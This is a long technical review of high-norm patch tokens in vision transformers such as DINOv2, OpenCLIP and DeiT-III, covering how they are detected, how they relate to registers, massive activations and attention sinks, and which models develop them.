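# High-norm patch tokens in vision transformers: what they store and how they arise

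## How a vision transformer represents an image

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small squares. It represents each square as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and revises that vector layer by layer. In many of these networks, a few squares, often in plain areas such as sky or wall, end up with vectors several times longer than the rest. These vectors are called high-norm tokens, or outlier tokens in many papers. They interfere with methods that find objects by comparing the vectors of different parts of an image. Researchers disagree over whether the long vectors carry information about the image or a nearly fixed pattern, and over whether the network uses them as memory or as a constant term in its attention computation.

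### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). It used the transformer, by then the standard network for text, with square patches of an image as input instead of words.

Take a color image of 518 x 518 pixels and a network with 14-pixel patches. The network cuts the image into a grid of 37 x 37 = 1,369 patches (in general N = HW/P², for an image of height H and width W and patches of side P). Each patch holds 14 x 14 x 3 = 588 color values. A learned matrix E turns these into a vector of width D, which is 1,024 in a model of the size called Large and stays the same through all the layers. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from one place in the grid to the next. With p_i for the pixels of patch i and e_i for its position embedding, the patch starts out as

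x_i = E p_i + e_i

This vector is called the patch token, and it keeps that name as later layers update it. Without position embeddings, the network would have no information about where each patch was in the image. In one test by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, removing them lowered accuracy only from about 64 percent to 61 percent.

The model also adds a class token, or [CLS], to the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It collects information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers, and its output is usually used as a summary of the whole image. The example image therefore enters the network as 1,370 tokens.

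### The residual stream, the norm and LayerNorm

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (several papers count the pair as one "block"). Neither block overwrites a token. Each computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result to it:

x ← x + Attention(LN(x)), then x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

The running vector x is the token's residual stream. Each block only adds to it, so the final vector is the starting embedding plus the sum of the blocks' outputs. If a token's final vector is very long, one or more blocks must have added a long vector, and we can look for those blocks.

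"Long" refers to the norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the vector:

‖x‖ = √(x_1² + x_2² + … + x_D²)

LN in the update rule stands for LayerNorm, a rescaling that the network applies to a token before each block reads it:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own D coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Doubling every coordinate of x leaves LN(x) the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So the next block receives only the pattern of a token's coordinates, not its length. Length still matters indirectly, because a contribution of a given size turns a short vector a lot but a long one very little. A token that has grown long therefore tends to keep its direction in later layers.

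### Attention blocks

Information passes between tokens only through attention. If the final vector for a patch of sky contains information about a dog elsewhere in the image, that information got there through attention.

Three learned matrices turn each normalized token into a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then receives a weighted average of all the values, with weights that depend on how well its query matches each key:

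a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the 1,370 weights for each query are positive and sum to one. A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A Large model has 16 heads per block, each with vectors of width d = 64. Another learned matrix maps their joined outputs back to width D.

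Because attention weights sum to one, a head cannot give every token a weight of zero. Even when nothing in the image is relevant to what the head computes, it must still distribute the weight among the tokens. The idea that some tokens serve as a constant term in attention is based on this constraint.

An attention map shows these weights for one query, usually that of [CLS] in the last layer. The query's weights on the 1,369 patches are arranged on the 37 x 37 grid, with one map per head. In a good map, the bright area coincides with an object. An attention artifact is a bright spot where the image shows nothing of interest.

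### MLP blocks and their neurons

The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in the Large model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Neuron j reads the normalized token through an input weight vector u_j and produces a single number, its activation h_j. It then adds its output weight vector w_j to the stream, scaled by that activation:

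h_j = GELU(u_j · LN(x) + b_j), output = Σ_j h_j w_j + c

GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. b_j and c are learned constants. Because w_j is fixed after training and only the activation varies with the token, a neuron can move a token only along one line. A neuron with a very large activation at one patch moves that patch's token far along this line.

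The largest DINOv2 model uses a slight variant called SwiGLU, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the token. Each neuron still has one activation and one output weight vector.

### The model families and their training

The same architecture turns up in model families with quite different training objectives.

In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained ViTs to predict the category of each photograph in ImageNet, using labels that people had assigned by hand.

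*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns to match images with texts. CLIP pairs a text encoder with an image encoder, which is a ViT in some versions. For a batch of N images and their N texts, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues used 400 million pairs from the internet and did not release them. OpenCLIP is the open-source counterpart. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenCLIP models on up to two billion public pairs in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*.

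DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), is self-supervised, so it needs no labels or text. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student receives large and small crops of an image, while the teacher receives only large ones. Each copy turns its [CLS] output into a probability distribution, p_s for the student and p_t for the teacher. Training minimizes −Σ p_t log p_s, so the student learns to predict the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. This loss sets no target for the patch tokens.

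*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) kept the [CLS] objective and added one for the patch outputs. The student received a crop with some patches hidden and was trained to match, at those positions, the patch outputs of a teacher that received the whole crop. Training used 142 million images and ended with a short phase at the 518 x 518 resolution of the example above. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to seven billion parameters.

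Model names give the model size followed by the side length of each patch in pixels, so ViT-L/14 is a Large model with patches 14 pixels on a side. In the table, the Small row follows Caron and colleagues, the giant row follows Oquab and colleagues, and the other three rows follow Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

| Size | Width D | Layers | Heads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (S) | 384 | 12 | 6 | 21 million |
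| Base (B) | 768 | 12 | 12 | 86 million |
| Large (L) | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 307 million |
| Huge (H) | 1,280 | 32 | 16 | 632 million |
| giant (g) | 1,536 | 40 | 24 | 1.1 billion |

Some studies add a Tiny model below Small. The lower-case g distinguishes that model from a larger one written with a capital G. Shapes vary a little between papers. Oquab and colleagues list 18 layers for their Base model, while the other papers list 12.

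### Linear probes

To find out what a token's vector contains, researchers commonly train a linear probe. They freeze the network, run many images through it, store the resulting vectors x, and fit a linear model

ŷ = W x + b

to predict some property y, such as the category of the image or the position of the patch. They then measure its accuracy on images it was not fitted to. Only W and b change, so whatever the probe predicts was already present in x in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

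A high probe score shows that a linear model can read the information from the representation, but not that the network itself reads it. A low score may mean only that the information is stored in a form no linear model can extract. Scores also depend on how the probe is trained. Caron and colleagues saw accuracy vary widely with the learning rate, and Oquab and colleagues trained probes under 52 combinations of settings and reported the best result. The usual input is [CLS], sometimes joined with the average of the patch tokens, but a probe can also be trained on a single patch token, which is more useful for studying high-norm tokens.

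### How the long vectors came to notice

DINO became known partly for its attention maps. Caron and colleagues found that the last-layer maps of [CLS] trace the outlines of objects, even though DINO was trained without labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made by thresholding the maps reach a Jaccard score (the overlap with the true object mask, divided by the union of the two) of 45.9 for DINO, against 27.3 for a ViT trained on labels.

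*Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOST, a method that uses DINO's features to find objects. These features are the patches' key vectors from the last attention layer, concatenated across heads.

1. Two patches count as similar if the dot product of their keys is zero or more.
2. The patch with the fewest similar patches becomes the seed. The reasoning is that an object usually covers less of the image than the background does, so its patches have fewer relatives.
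3. From the patches with the fewest relatives (typically the lowest 100), LOST adds those similar to the seed.
4. It marks every patch whose key has a non-negative total dot product with the keys of this group, keeps the connected region around the seed, and draws a box around it.

LOST with a small DINO model put its box on an object in 61.9 percent of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The best earlier method in the comparison did so in 54.5 percent.

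DINOv2 should have scored even higher than DINO, because its frozen features give good segmentation and depth estimates with only a linear model on top. But when Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) ran LOST on DINOv2 features in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, the score on the same benchmark was 35.3, which is 26 points below DINO's. The comparison isn't exact, because the DINOv2 model was a Large one and the DINO model a Small one with 16-pixel patches, but a larger and newer model would hardly be expected to do so much worse for that reason.

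The attention maps of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had bright spots in the background, while DINO's had none. Darcet and colleagues measured the patch tokens at these spots and found output norms roughly ten times those of the other tokens. About 2 percent of tokens were affected, which would be some 27 of the 1,369 in the example image. Even so few can greatly degrade LOST's results, because LOST selects a seed that resembles little else in the image, and a high-norm token on a bare wall may fit that description better than any part of a dog.

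Darcet and colleagues suspected, partly from linear probes, that the network was reusing the tokens of uninformative patches for internal computation, so they added register tokens, which the model may use instead. A register token is an extra input token with a learned starting vector. It corresponds to no patch, passes through every layer with the other tokens, and is discarded at the output.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 again with four registers. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the LOST score rose from 35.3 to 55.4. This comparison is much cleaner than the one with DINO because model size and training data were the same. With registers, DeiT-III's score also rose, from 11.7 to 27.1. OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, but for that model they had run LOST on the value vectors, where the spots did not show up even without registers. DINOv2 with registers still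 scored below DINO's 61.9, so the high-norm tokens may not explain the whole gap between the two models.

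## What counts as a high-norm token

Darcet and colleagues described the high-norm tokens in DINOv2 as having roughly ten times the norm of the others. That description is enough to spot them in a picture, but counting them or comparing models requires a rule for classifying each token. The published rules differ, and one of them flags tokens even in models that have no high-norm tokens.

### Where to measure the norm

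Write x_i^(ℓ) for the residual stream of patch i after layer ℓ. The patch token is high-norm at that layer if

‖x_i^(ℓ)‖ > τ

where the cutoff τ lies far above the norms of most patch tokens in the same model at the same layer. So there are two choices to make, the layer and the cutoff.

Most studies measure token norms at the last layer, before the final LayerNorm, which removes most of the differences in norm between tokens. Before the learned scale γ and shift β are applied, LayerNorm's output always has norm √D (39.2 for D = 1,536), whatever the norm of the input.

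The norm also has to be measured on the residual stream, not on the queries, keys or values computed from it, because the norm of a token's key is a poor guide to the norm of the token itself. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) mapped the norms of all four vectors in the last block of several models. In the Small DINOv2 model, some tokens had unusually high key norms but unusually low query and value norms, and most of these tokens had ordinary norms in the residual stream. In a Base OpenCLIP model, clusters of tokens had low query, key and value norms but high norms in the block's output.

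### Where to put the cutoff

Darcet and colleagues plotted the output norms of DINOv2-g over a small set of images. Most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, and a small, separate group had much higher norms. They set the cutoff at 150, between the two groups, and 2.37 percent of tokens exceeded it, which would be about 32 of the 1,369 patches in a 518 x 518 image. Because the groups are so far apart, a somewhat higher or lower cutoff would select nearly the same tokens. DINO's output norms showed no second group.

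The cutoff of 150 does not carry over to other models. Darcet and colleagues warned that this "hand-picked" value could vary. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, kept 150 for DINOv2-L but used 75 for OpenCLIP. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that most norms in a Small DeiT-III model lay between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would flag almost every token.

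Baxevanakis and colleagues set the cutoff for each model at the 98th percentile of all output token norms, computed over 5,000 ImageNet validation images, instead of picking it by hand. This works on any scale, but it flags 2 percent of the tokens whatever the distribution looks like. In DINO, which has no outliers, it would flag about four of the 196 patches in an average 224 x 224 image. They used the Small DINOv2 model, whose norm maps looked clean, as a contrast case. The flagged patches there resembled their neighbors less than other patches did, the reverse of what they saw in DINOv2-g, so the same rule had selected a different kind of token in each model.

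When high-norm tokens form a separate group, the percentile rule gives similar results to the hand-picked one. If 2.37 percent of tokens belong to that group, a top-2-percent rule misses about one in six of them. The missed tokens make up less than half a percent of the tokens labeled normal, so they would barely change averages over those tokens.

The shape of the distribution is more informative than either number. Baxevanakis and colleagues found two humps in their Base OpenCLIP model, as in DINOv2-g. The norms of the Small DeiT-III model formed a single hump with a long tail from about 900 to 1,400, and those of the Base DINOv2 model formed a single narrow, symmetric hump. Only the two-humped distribution has a natural place for a cutoff. In the DeiT-III model, some tokens have larger norms than most, but no gap separates them from the rest, so any cutoff in the tail is a convention.

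Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, used a rule that ignores length. From the network's weights they computed one direction ν for each layer, the singular defect direction, and measured how closely each token aligns with it:

l_i = | (x_i / ‖x_i‖) · ν |

The value is 1 if the token points along ν or directly opposite to it, and 0 if it is perpendicular. A token counts as defective if its l_i is more than four standard deviations from the mean over the image's tokens. Because the formula divides each token by its norm, the test misses high-norm tokens that point elsewhere and may flag low-norm tokens that point along ν. This makes little difference in DINOv2-g, where the high-norm tokens share nearly the same direction. On 500 ImageNet images, the average norm was 434.0 for high-norm tokens and 57.6 for normal tokens, so a cutoff of 150 falls well between the two averages.

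The four-deviation rule can flag at most 5.9 percent of an image's tokens for strong alignment, or 80 tokens in an image of 1,369 patches. This is because in any set of numbers, at most 1/(1 + k²) of them can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 1/17 for k = 4. If 10 percent of an image's tokens were defective and equally well aligned, the rule would flag none of them, because they would themselves raise the standard deviation. At 2.37 percent this isn't a problem, since the defective tokens would lie 6.4 standard deviations above the mean if they all had one value of l and all the other tokens had another. In a model without outliers, the rule would flag very few tokens. If the l_i followed a bell curve, about 6 tokens in 100,000 would lie four or more standard deviations from the mean.

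| Study | Model | Rule | Flags tokens when there are no outliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | DINOv2-g | norm above 150, last layer | no, if the cutoff fits the model's scale |
| Jiang and colleagues | OpenCLIP | norm above 75 | no, if the cutoff fits the model's scale |
| Jiang and colleagues | DINOv2-L | norm above 150, second-to-last layer | no, if the cutoff fits the model's scale |
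| Baxevanakis and colleagues | each model tested | norm in the top 2 percent, last layer | yes, always 2 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | DINOv2-g | alignment with ν more than four standard deviations from the mean, at each layer | rarely |

A percentage of high-norm tokens shows how common they are only if the rule for selecting them could have given a different percentage. The 2.37 percent in DINOv2-g was measured, but Baxevanakis and colleagues fixed their 2 percent in advance.

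### Massive activations

High-norm tokens are easy to confuse with related concepts such as massive activations. The token vectors of one image at one layer form the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the D coordinates. A high-norm token is a row of X with a large norm, while a massive activation is a single entry with a very large absolute value.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the second term, "massive activations", in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. An entry qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the matrix. They call the definition loose and wrote it for language models. In one of these, LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2.

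An illustration with made-up coordinates shows how the two notions relate. DINOv2-g has 1,536 coordinates. If a normal token of norm 57.6 spread its length evenly, each coordinate would have a magnitude of 57.6/√1,536, or about 1.5. Now set one coordinate to 430 and leave the others alone:

√(57.6² + 430²) ≈ 434

This norm of about 434 is almost exactly the average that Wang and colleagues measured for high-norm tokens, so a single coordinate could account for the entire difference in length. But multiplying all 1,536 coordinates by 7.5 would give the same norm without any coordinate exceeding about 11, so we can't tell from a high norm alone whether a token has a massive activation.

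The next block receives very different inputs from these two tokens because LayerNorm divides each token by the standard deviation of its coordinates. That standard deviation is about 1.5 in the normal token and about 11 in the token with the single large coordinate. After LayerNorm, the large coordinate is about 39 and the others are about 0.13, compared with about 1 in the normal token, so one coordinate dominates the vector the block receives. The token that grew evenly comes out of LayerNorm the same as the normal token.

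(In the illustration the large coordinate is only about 290 times the typical one. It would pass the first half of the definition and fall short on the second, which suggests that the factor of 1,000 should not be taken too literally for vision transformers.)

Sun and colleagues examined the individual values in the token vectors of three Large vision transformers, from CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. MAE (masked autoencoder) is a self-supervised method that trains a network to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches. In the second-to-last layer of the CLIP and DINOv2 models, fewer than four values per image were far larger than all the others. They appeared in the same few dimensions from image to image, but in different patches. Across 1,000 images, the largest values stayed close to their means, and Sun and colleagues interpret them as fixed biases. Such values can appear as early as the second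 layer in language models, but they appeared later in the vision transformers, at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP.

Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the Base and Large MAE models or in the Small DINOv2 model. In the giant DINOv2 model trained with four registers, they found massive activations only in one register, which was always the same one. Because no patch token had them, this model had no high-norm tokens by the definition used here.

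The counts don't match either. Fewer than four entries means at most three patches per image, while 2 percent of patches would be 27 on the 37 x 37 grid and about five on a 16 x 16 grid. The 2.37 percent comes from the giant model and the entry count from the Large one, so model size may explain the gap. Some tokens may also pass a norm cutoff without having an entry that stands out in a plot of the whole matrix. Sun and colleagues did not report how many of the high-norm patches carried a massive activation.

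### Outlier feature dimensions

In the Large MAE model, one coordinate, number 927, was large in every token. This makes a large column in the matrix X, called an outlier feature or outlier feature dimension. It doesn't produce high-norm tokens. If we set the same coordinate to 430 in all the tokens of the illustration, they would all have a norm of about 434 and none would stand out.

Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations in language models occur in the same dimensions as outlier features. They used an existing definition, which counts a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 text sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25. Massive activations occurred in none of them.

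Siméoni and colleagues found outlier dimensions while training DINOv3. Registers had dealt with the high-norm patches, but a few coordinates still grew extremely large. These coordinates were large across patches and images, and the norms of different patches stayed stable relative to one another. The coordinates' values grew during training and with depth, peaking in the output layer.

Removing these dimensions from the trained model barely changed its performance, but penalizing them during training hurt it. The final LayerNorm had learned to scale them down strongly, and Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it before using the features. Most norm maps are taken before that LayerNorm, so they include these dimensions at full size. A dimension that is large in every token adds the same amount to every squared norm, which raises the whole map and reduces the ratio between high-norm and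 low-norm tokens.

### Attention artifacts and attention sinks

The remaining two notions concern attention weights. An attention artifact appears in the attention map of a single query, usually [CLS]. An attention sink receives a large weight from most queries, so its average weight across all queries is high. A sink in the background will normally appear as an artifact in the [CLS] map, but an artifact need not be a sink, since [CLS] could attend strongly to a patch that the other tokens attend to only weakly.

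Studies don't always distinguish these. Jiang and colleagues report that attention sinks emerge right after high norms, in consecutive layers, in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2-L. But they plotted the largest attention weight that [CLS] gives to any patch, which is strictly a measure of artifacts. Sun and colleagues show that in the giant DINOv2 model with registers, [CLS] directs most of its last-layer attention to the register with the massive activations. The patch tokens plausibly also attend mostly to that register, but showing this requires the attention weights of many queries.

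Darcet and colleagues used "artifact," "outlier" and "high-norm token" more or less interchangeably. This caused no problems in DINOv2-g, where the attention map and the map of norms look nearly the same. Baxevanakis and colleagues object that the equivalence fails in other models, with DINOv2-L as their main example.

### The case of DINOv2-L

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the last-layer attention map of [CLS], averaged over heads, with the map of output norms for the same images in the Large DINOv2 model. The attention map had dominant bright spots where the norm map was much clearer. They concluded that these spots were high-attention tokens, not high-norm tokens, though their appendix notes that a very small number of high-norm tokens did remain in the final map, enough to spoil its appearance.

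Jiang and colleagues tracked the largest patch norm through each layer of the same architecture across 1,000 images. It jumped at the MLP block of layer 17 (layers are numbered 0 to 23), and artifacts appeared in the attention maps around layer 18. The largest norm dropped again in the last layer, which made outliers hard to tell from normal tokens, so they identified the outliers at the output of layer 22. Sun and colleagues had seen the same drop in single coordinates, where the massive activations of DINOv2-L are present in its later layers but absent from the output of the final one.

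The drop may explain the mismatch between the two maps, although none of the three papers draws this inference. The last block computes its attention weights from the output of layer 22, whereas the norm map shows the tokens after that block's attention and MLP have added their contributions. If those contributions cancel most of a high-norm token's vector, the attention map will show a bright spot at a patch whose norm is nearly ordinary in the norm map. On this reading, the bright spots in DINOv2-L are high-norm tokens, and the comparison missed them because it measured their norms one layer too late.

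A simple check would be to compare the bright spots in the attention maps that Baxevanakis and colleagues published with the norms of the same patches at layer 22. If the bright spots have high norms, DINOv2-L is no exception to the link between artifacts and high norms, but any bright spots with ordinary norms would be counterexamples.

Darcet and colleagues, however, found high norms at the output of a Large DINOv2 model without registers. They had trained it themselves on ImageNet-22k, a labeled collection larger than the usual ImageNet, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the publicly released model, trained on the original DINOv2 images. The late drop may therefore be specific to the released model rather than a result of the architecture. Either way, the absence of high norms in the last layer is weak evidence that a model has no high-norm tokens, and a study that relies on it should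 also report the norms of the preceding layers.

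## Which patches, which models and when in training

Darcet and colleagues proposed that "large, sufficiently trained models" learn to recognize patches with redundant content and reuse the tokens of those patches for other purposes. This hypothesis gives three conditions for high-norm tokens: a redundant patch, a large model and a long training run. These conditions are easier to check than what the network does with the tokens, but the evidence for them is uneven.

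### Patches that resemble their neighbors

A patch is redundant if the patches around it show nearly the same thing, as in a clear sky. To measure this, Darcet and colleagues took the vector z_i = E p_i that the patch embedding layer computes from each patch's pixels. They compared it with the vectors of the patch's four neighbors, using cosine similarity:

cos(z_i, z_j) = z_i · z_j / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_j‖)

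Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then split the patches by whether their output tokens had norms above or below 150, and plotted each group's similarities.

The test relates the similarity between patches before the first layer to the norms of their tokens at the end of the network. At the start, attention has not yet moved information between patches, so z_i depends only on the pixels of patch i, and high similarity cannot result from the token's later growth. The test would be ambiguous with tokens from a late layer, because two neighboring high-norm tokens in the sky might be similar only because both had grown in the same direction.

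In DINOv2-g, the patches that later became high-norm were very similar to their neighbors, more so than normal patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 ImageNet images and got the same result. They estimate that a high-norm token is about 2.5 times as likely as a normal one to lie in a low-information area. The exact ratio depends on how closely a patch must resemble its neighbors to count as low-information.

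We can use this ratio to work out how much redundancy leaves unexplained. Suppose that a share f of the normal patches lies in low-information areas. The share of high-norm patches there is then 2.5f. Since this study labeled 2 percent of all tokens as high-norm, their proportion among the low-information patches is

(0.02 × 2.5f) / (0.02 × 2.5f + 0.98 × f) ≈ 0.05

The result doesn't depend on f, the fraction of the image that counts as low-information, because f cancels. About 95 percent of the patches in low-information areas still have tokens with normal norms. Redundancy makes a patch more likely to become high-norm, but something else must determine which redundant patches do.

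The link between redundancy and high norms also appears in other plain vision transformers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found it in Base OpenCLIP and Medium DeiT-III models (Medium is between Small and Base). Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a CLIP-based image encoder in *SinkPruner*, a method for discarding superfluous image tokens in language models that accept images. Most norms were below 60, and about 1 percent of the tokens formed a separate group between roughly 60 and 250. The 1 percent of tokens with the highest norms again came from patches that closely resembled their neighbors.

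The Small DINOv2 model has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so its opposite result is not evidence against the link.

The same problem affects *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026). The study used the top 2.37 percent of patch tokens at layer 8 of the Small DINOv2 model, a percentage measured in the giant model. Using a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a vector down into a few active features), it found that these tokens mostly reflected background and texture. Removing the five most active features lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by only 0.31 percent, compared with 0.65 percent in a control that used features from all the tokens. We would expect an effect this small from ordinary tokens, so I would not treat the study as evidence about high-norm tokens in larger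 models.

### Borders and stripes

High-norm tokens are more common near the edges of the image than in the middle. Darcet and colleagues mapped how often the token at each grid position exceeded the cutoff. At some positions it did so in more than 20 percent of images, although only about 2 percent of all tokens are high-norm. They attribute the higher rate near the edges to the fact that photographers usually center the subject, so patches there tend to show background.

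This fits the redundancy test but doesn't show whether position itself matters. One could test this by comparing border patches with central patches that resemble their neighbors equally closely. If the border patches still became high-norm more often, image content alone could not explain the difference.

A second pattern in the map suggests that position does matter. In the official DINOv2 model, the frequencies formed vertical stripes, which the content of photographs would not explain. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the position embeddings.

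DINOv2 had a 16 x 16 grid of position embeddings. During training, the code shrank this grid to 7 x 7 for 98-pixel crops, using bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value from the few old values nearest to it. At this reduction, the sampling points are more than two cells apart, so some of the old columns contribute much more than others. Antialiasing prevents this by averaging over a wider area, but the original code didn't apply it.

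The gradients that update the position embeddings pass back through the same interpolation. When Darcet and colleagues sent a gradient of one through it, they got stripes similar to those in the map. Some columns of position embeddings had therefore received systematically larger updates than others. Models they trained with antialiasing had no stripes.

The stripes are a quirk of one implementation, but they show that two patches with identical pixels can have different chances of becoming high-norm if they are in different columns. The position embedding must therefore have some influence.

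### Model size

Darcet and colleagues plotted the output norms of DINOv2 models in six sizes (Tiny, Small, Base, Large, Huge and giant), and only the three largest had outliers. The smallest of these, Large, has about 300 million parameters.

Much smaller models in other families have high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them in the Base models of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, which have 86 million parameters each. They also report outliers in the Large versions, but for those they cite bright spots in attention maps rather than a plot of norms.

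Baxevanakis and colleagues reported outliers in even smaller models. They include DeiT-III Small, which is debatable because its norm distribution has only one peak. Their OpenCLIP result is stronger. The Base model had at least as many high-norm tokens as the Huge model, and its norms reached much higher values, even though the Huge model has about seven times as many parameters.

That comparison is enough to reject the idea that outliers simply increase with model size. It doesn't show that small OpenCLIP models are more prone to outliers, because the models came from a public library whose checkpoints can differ in patch size and training data as well as in width and depth.

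High-norm patches also appeared in a model far larger than DINOv2-g. While developing DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters and no registers for 150,000 iterations, and its norm maps had bright patches in the sky and other plain areas.

| Family | Sizes | High-norm tokens at the output? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Base | no | Darcet and colleagues |
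| DINOv2 | Tiny, Small, Base | no | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | Large, Huge, giant | yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv3 without registers | 7 billion parameters | yes | Siméoni and colleagues |
| DeiT-III | Small | long tail, no separate group | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DeiT-III | Base | yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP | Base | yes | Darcet and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP | Huge | yes | Baxevanakis and colleagues |

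Only Li and colleagues report that DINO also has a small group of high-norm outliers. They give no count for DINO, and their figures for DINOv2 (a cutoff of 150 and a share of 2.37 percent) are identical to those of Darcet and colleagues. Their report is weak evidence against the other studies, which found no such outliers in DINO.

The negative results for small DINOv2 models may reflect how the models were trained as well as their size. Oquab and colleagues trained only the giant model from scratch among the large-scale models they released. They distilled the smaller ones, including Small and Base, from it by training each to reproduce the giant model's outputs. This is less of a concern for the size series of Darcet and colleagues, because it includes Tiny and Huge models, which are not among the released sizes and must have come from separate runs.

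The size series also relies on output norms, which could miss outliers that fade in the last layer, like those that Jiang and colleagues tracked in the released Large model. The Small model is less likely to have such hidden outliers, since it has no massive activations. For the Base model, the only evidence is the output norms.

The hypothesis's condition that the model be large holds for DINOv2, but not for ViTs in general. A ViT with 86 million parameters can have high-norm tokens or lack them, depending on its training.

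### Hierarchical transformers

The models discussed so far keep the same grid of patches from the first layer to the last. Hierarchical vision transformers start with small patches and merge them, so later layers work on fewer, coarser tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested two such families, Swin and PVT. In Swin, each token attends only to tokens in the same window, and the windows shift between layers so that information can spread. PVT shrinks the set of keys and values to reduce the computation in attention, and it uses convolutions, which mix neighboring positions directly. Both families average the final tokens to summarize the image instead of using a class token.

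High-norm tokens appeared in both PVT and Swin models with fewer than 90 million parameters. In PVT, they were concentrated in a few places, much as in plain ViTs, and the norms formed two separate groups in every version except the smallest, PVT-b0. The version the study examined most closely, PVT-b2, has only 25.4 million parameters, close to the size of a Small ViT. In Swin, the high-norm tokens formed clusters that covered coherent parts of the scene. These clusters look less like isolated defects and may be a different phenomenon.

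The link between high norm and redundancy is much weaker in Swin-S and PVT-b2. In Swin-S, high-norm patches were only marginally more similar to their neighbors than normal patches were. In PVT-b2, there was no meaningful difference because the similarity was near zero for both groups. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the link depends on the architecture.

That may be right, but the test doesn't transfer well to a hierarchical model. For a 224-pixel image, the first layer of PVT places a patch every 4 pixels, giving a 56 x 56 grid, but the output grid is only 7 x 7. Each output token therefore corresponds to 64 of the original patches, some of which may be redundant and others not. The test relies on each output token corresponding to one patch, as it does in a plain ViT.

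The near-zero similarities are also strange. PVT's first patches are 7 pixels wide and start every 4 pixels, so adjacent patches share three of their seven columns. In a plain sky, they should have nearly the same embedding. If their measured similarity is still near zero, the measurement probably doesn't capture redundancy in this model, and the result is weak evidence either way. A fairer test would compare the pixels under each output token with those under its neighbors.

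High-norm tokens can form without a class token and in models of modest size, as they do in the hierarchical models. Any explanation that relies on an exchange between patches and [CLS] would need to be adapted for these models.

### When in training they appear

Darcet and colleagues tracked the distribution of output norms as the giant DINOv2 model trained. A separate group of high-norm tokens appeared only after the first third of training, so a partly trained model can work without them.

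The second group's appearance after a third of training could depend on the number of weight updates, the number of images seen, a level of ability the model has to reach first, or a point in the schedule, since training runs often lower the learning rate as they proceed. Separating these possibilities would require training the same model with several schedules and lengths and recording when the second group appears in each.

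Siméoni and colleagues saw high-norm patches in a DINOv3 model without registers that had trained for only 150,000 iterations, 15 percent of the full run's one million. The one-third mark in DINOv2 is therefore not a fixed fraction that applies to other models. The DINOv3 recipe also holds the learning rate constant after warm-up, so high-norm tokens can form without a falling learning rate. The DINOv3 model may have reached the necessary stage sooner because it is larger, but the data and batch size also changed between DINOv2 and DINOv3.

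Small DINOv2 models may lack high-norm tokens either because they can't develop them or because they weren't trained for long enough. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Training a Base model for several times the usual length would be a good test. If high-norm tokens appeared, model size would matter only because it speeds up a process that also happens in small models.

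In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tracked a related quantity in models trained on labels. For each image, they found the patch whose output had the highest cosine similarity to the class token, which summarizes the image. Their Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which that patch lies inside the box around the labeled object. A low score means that the patch is usually in the background.

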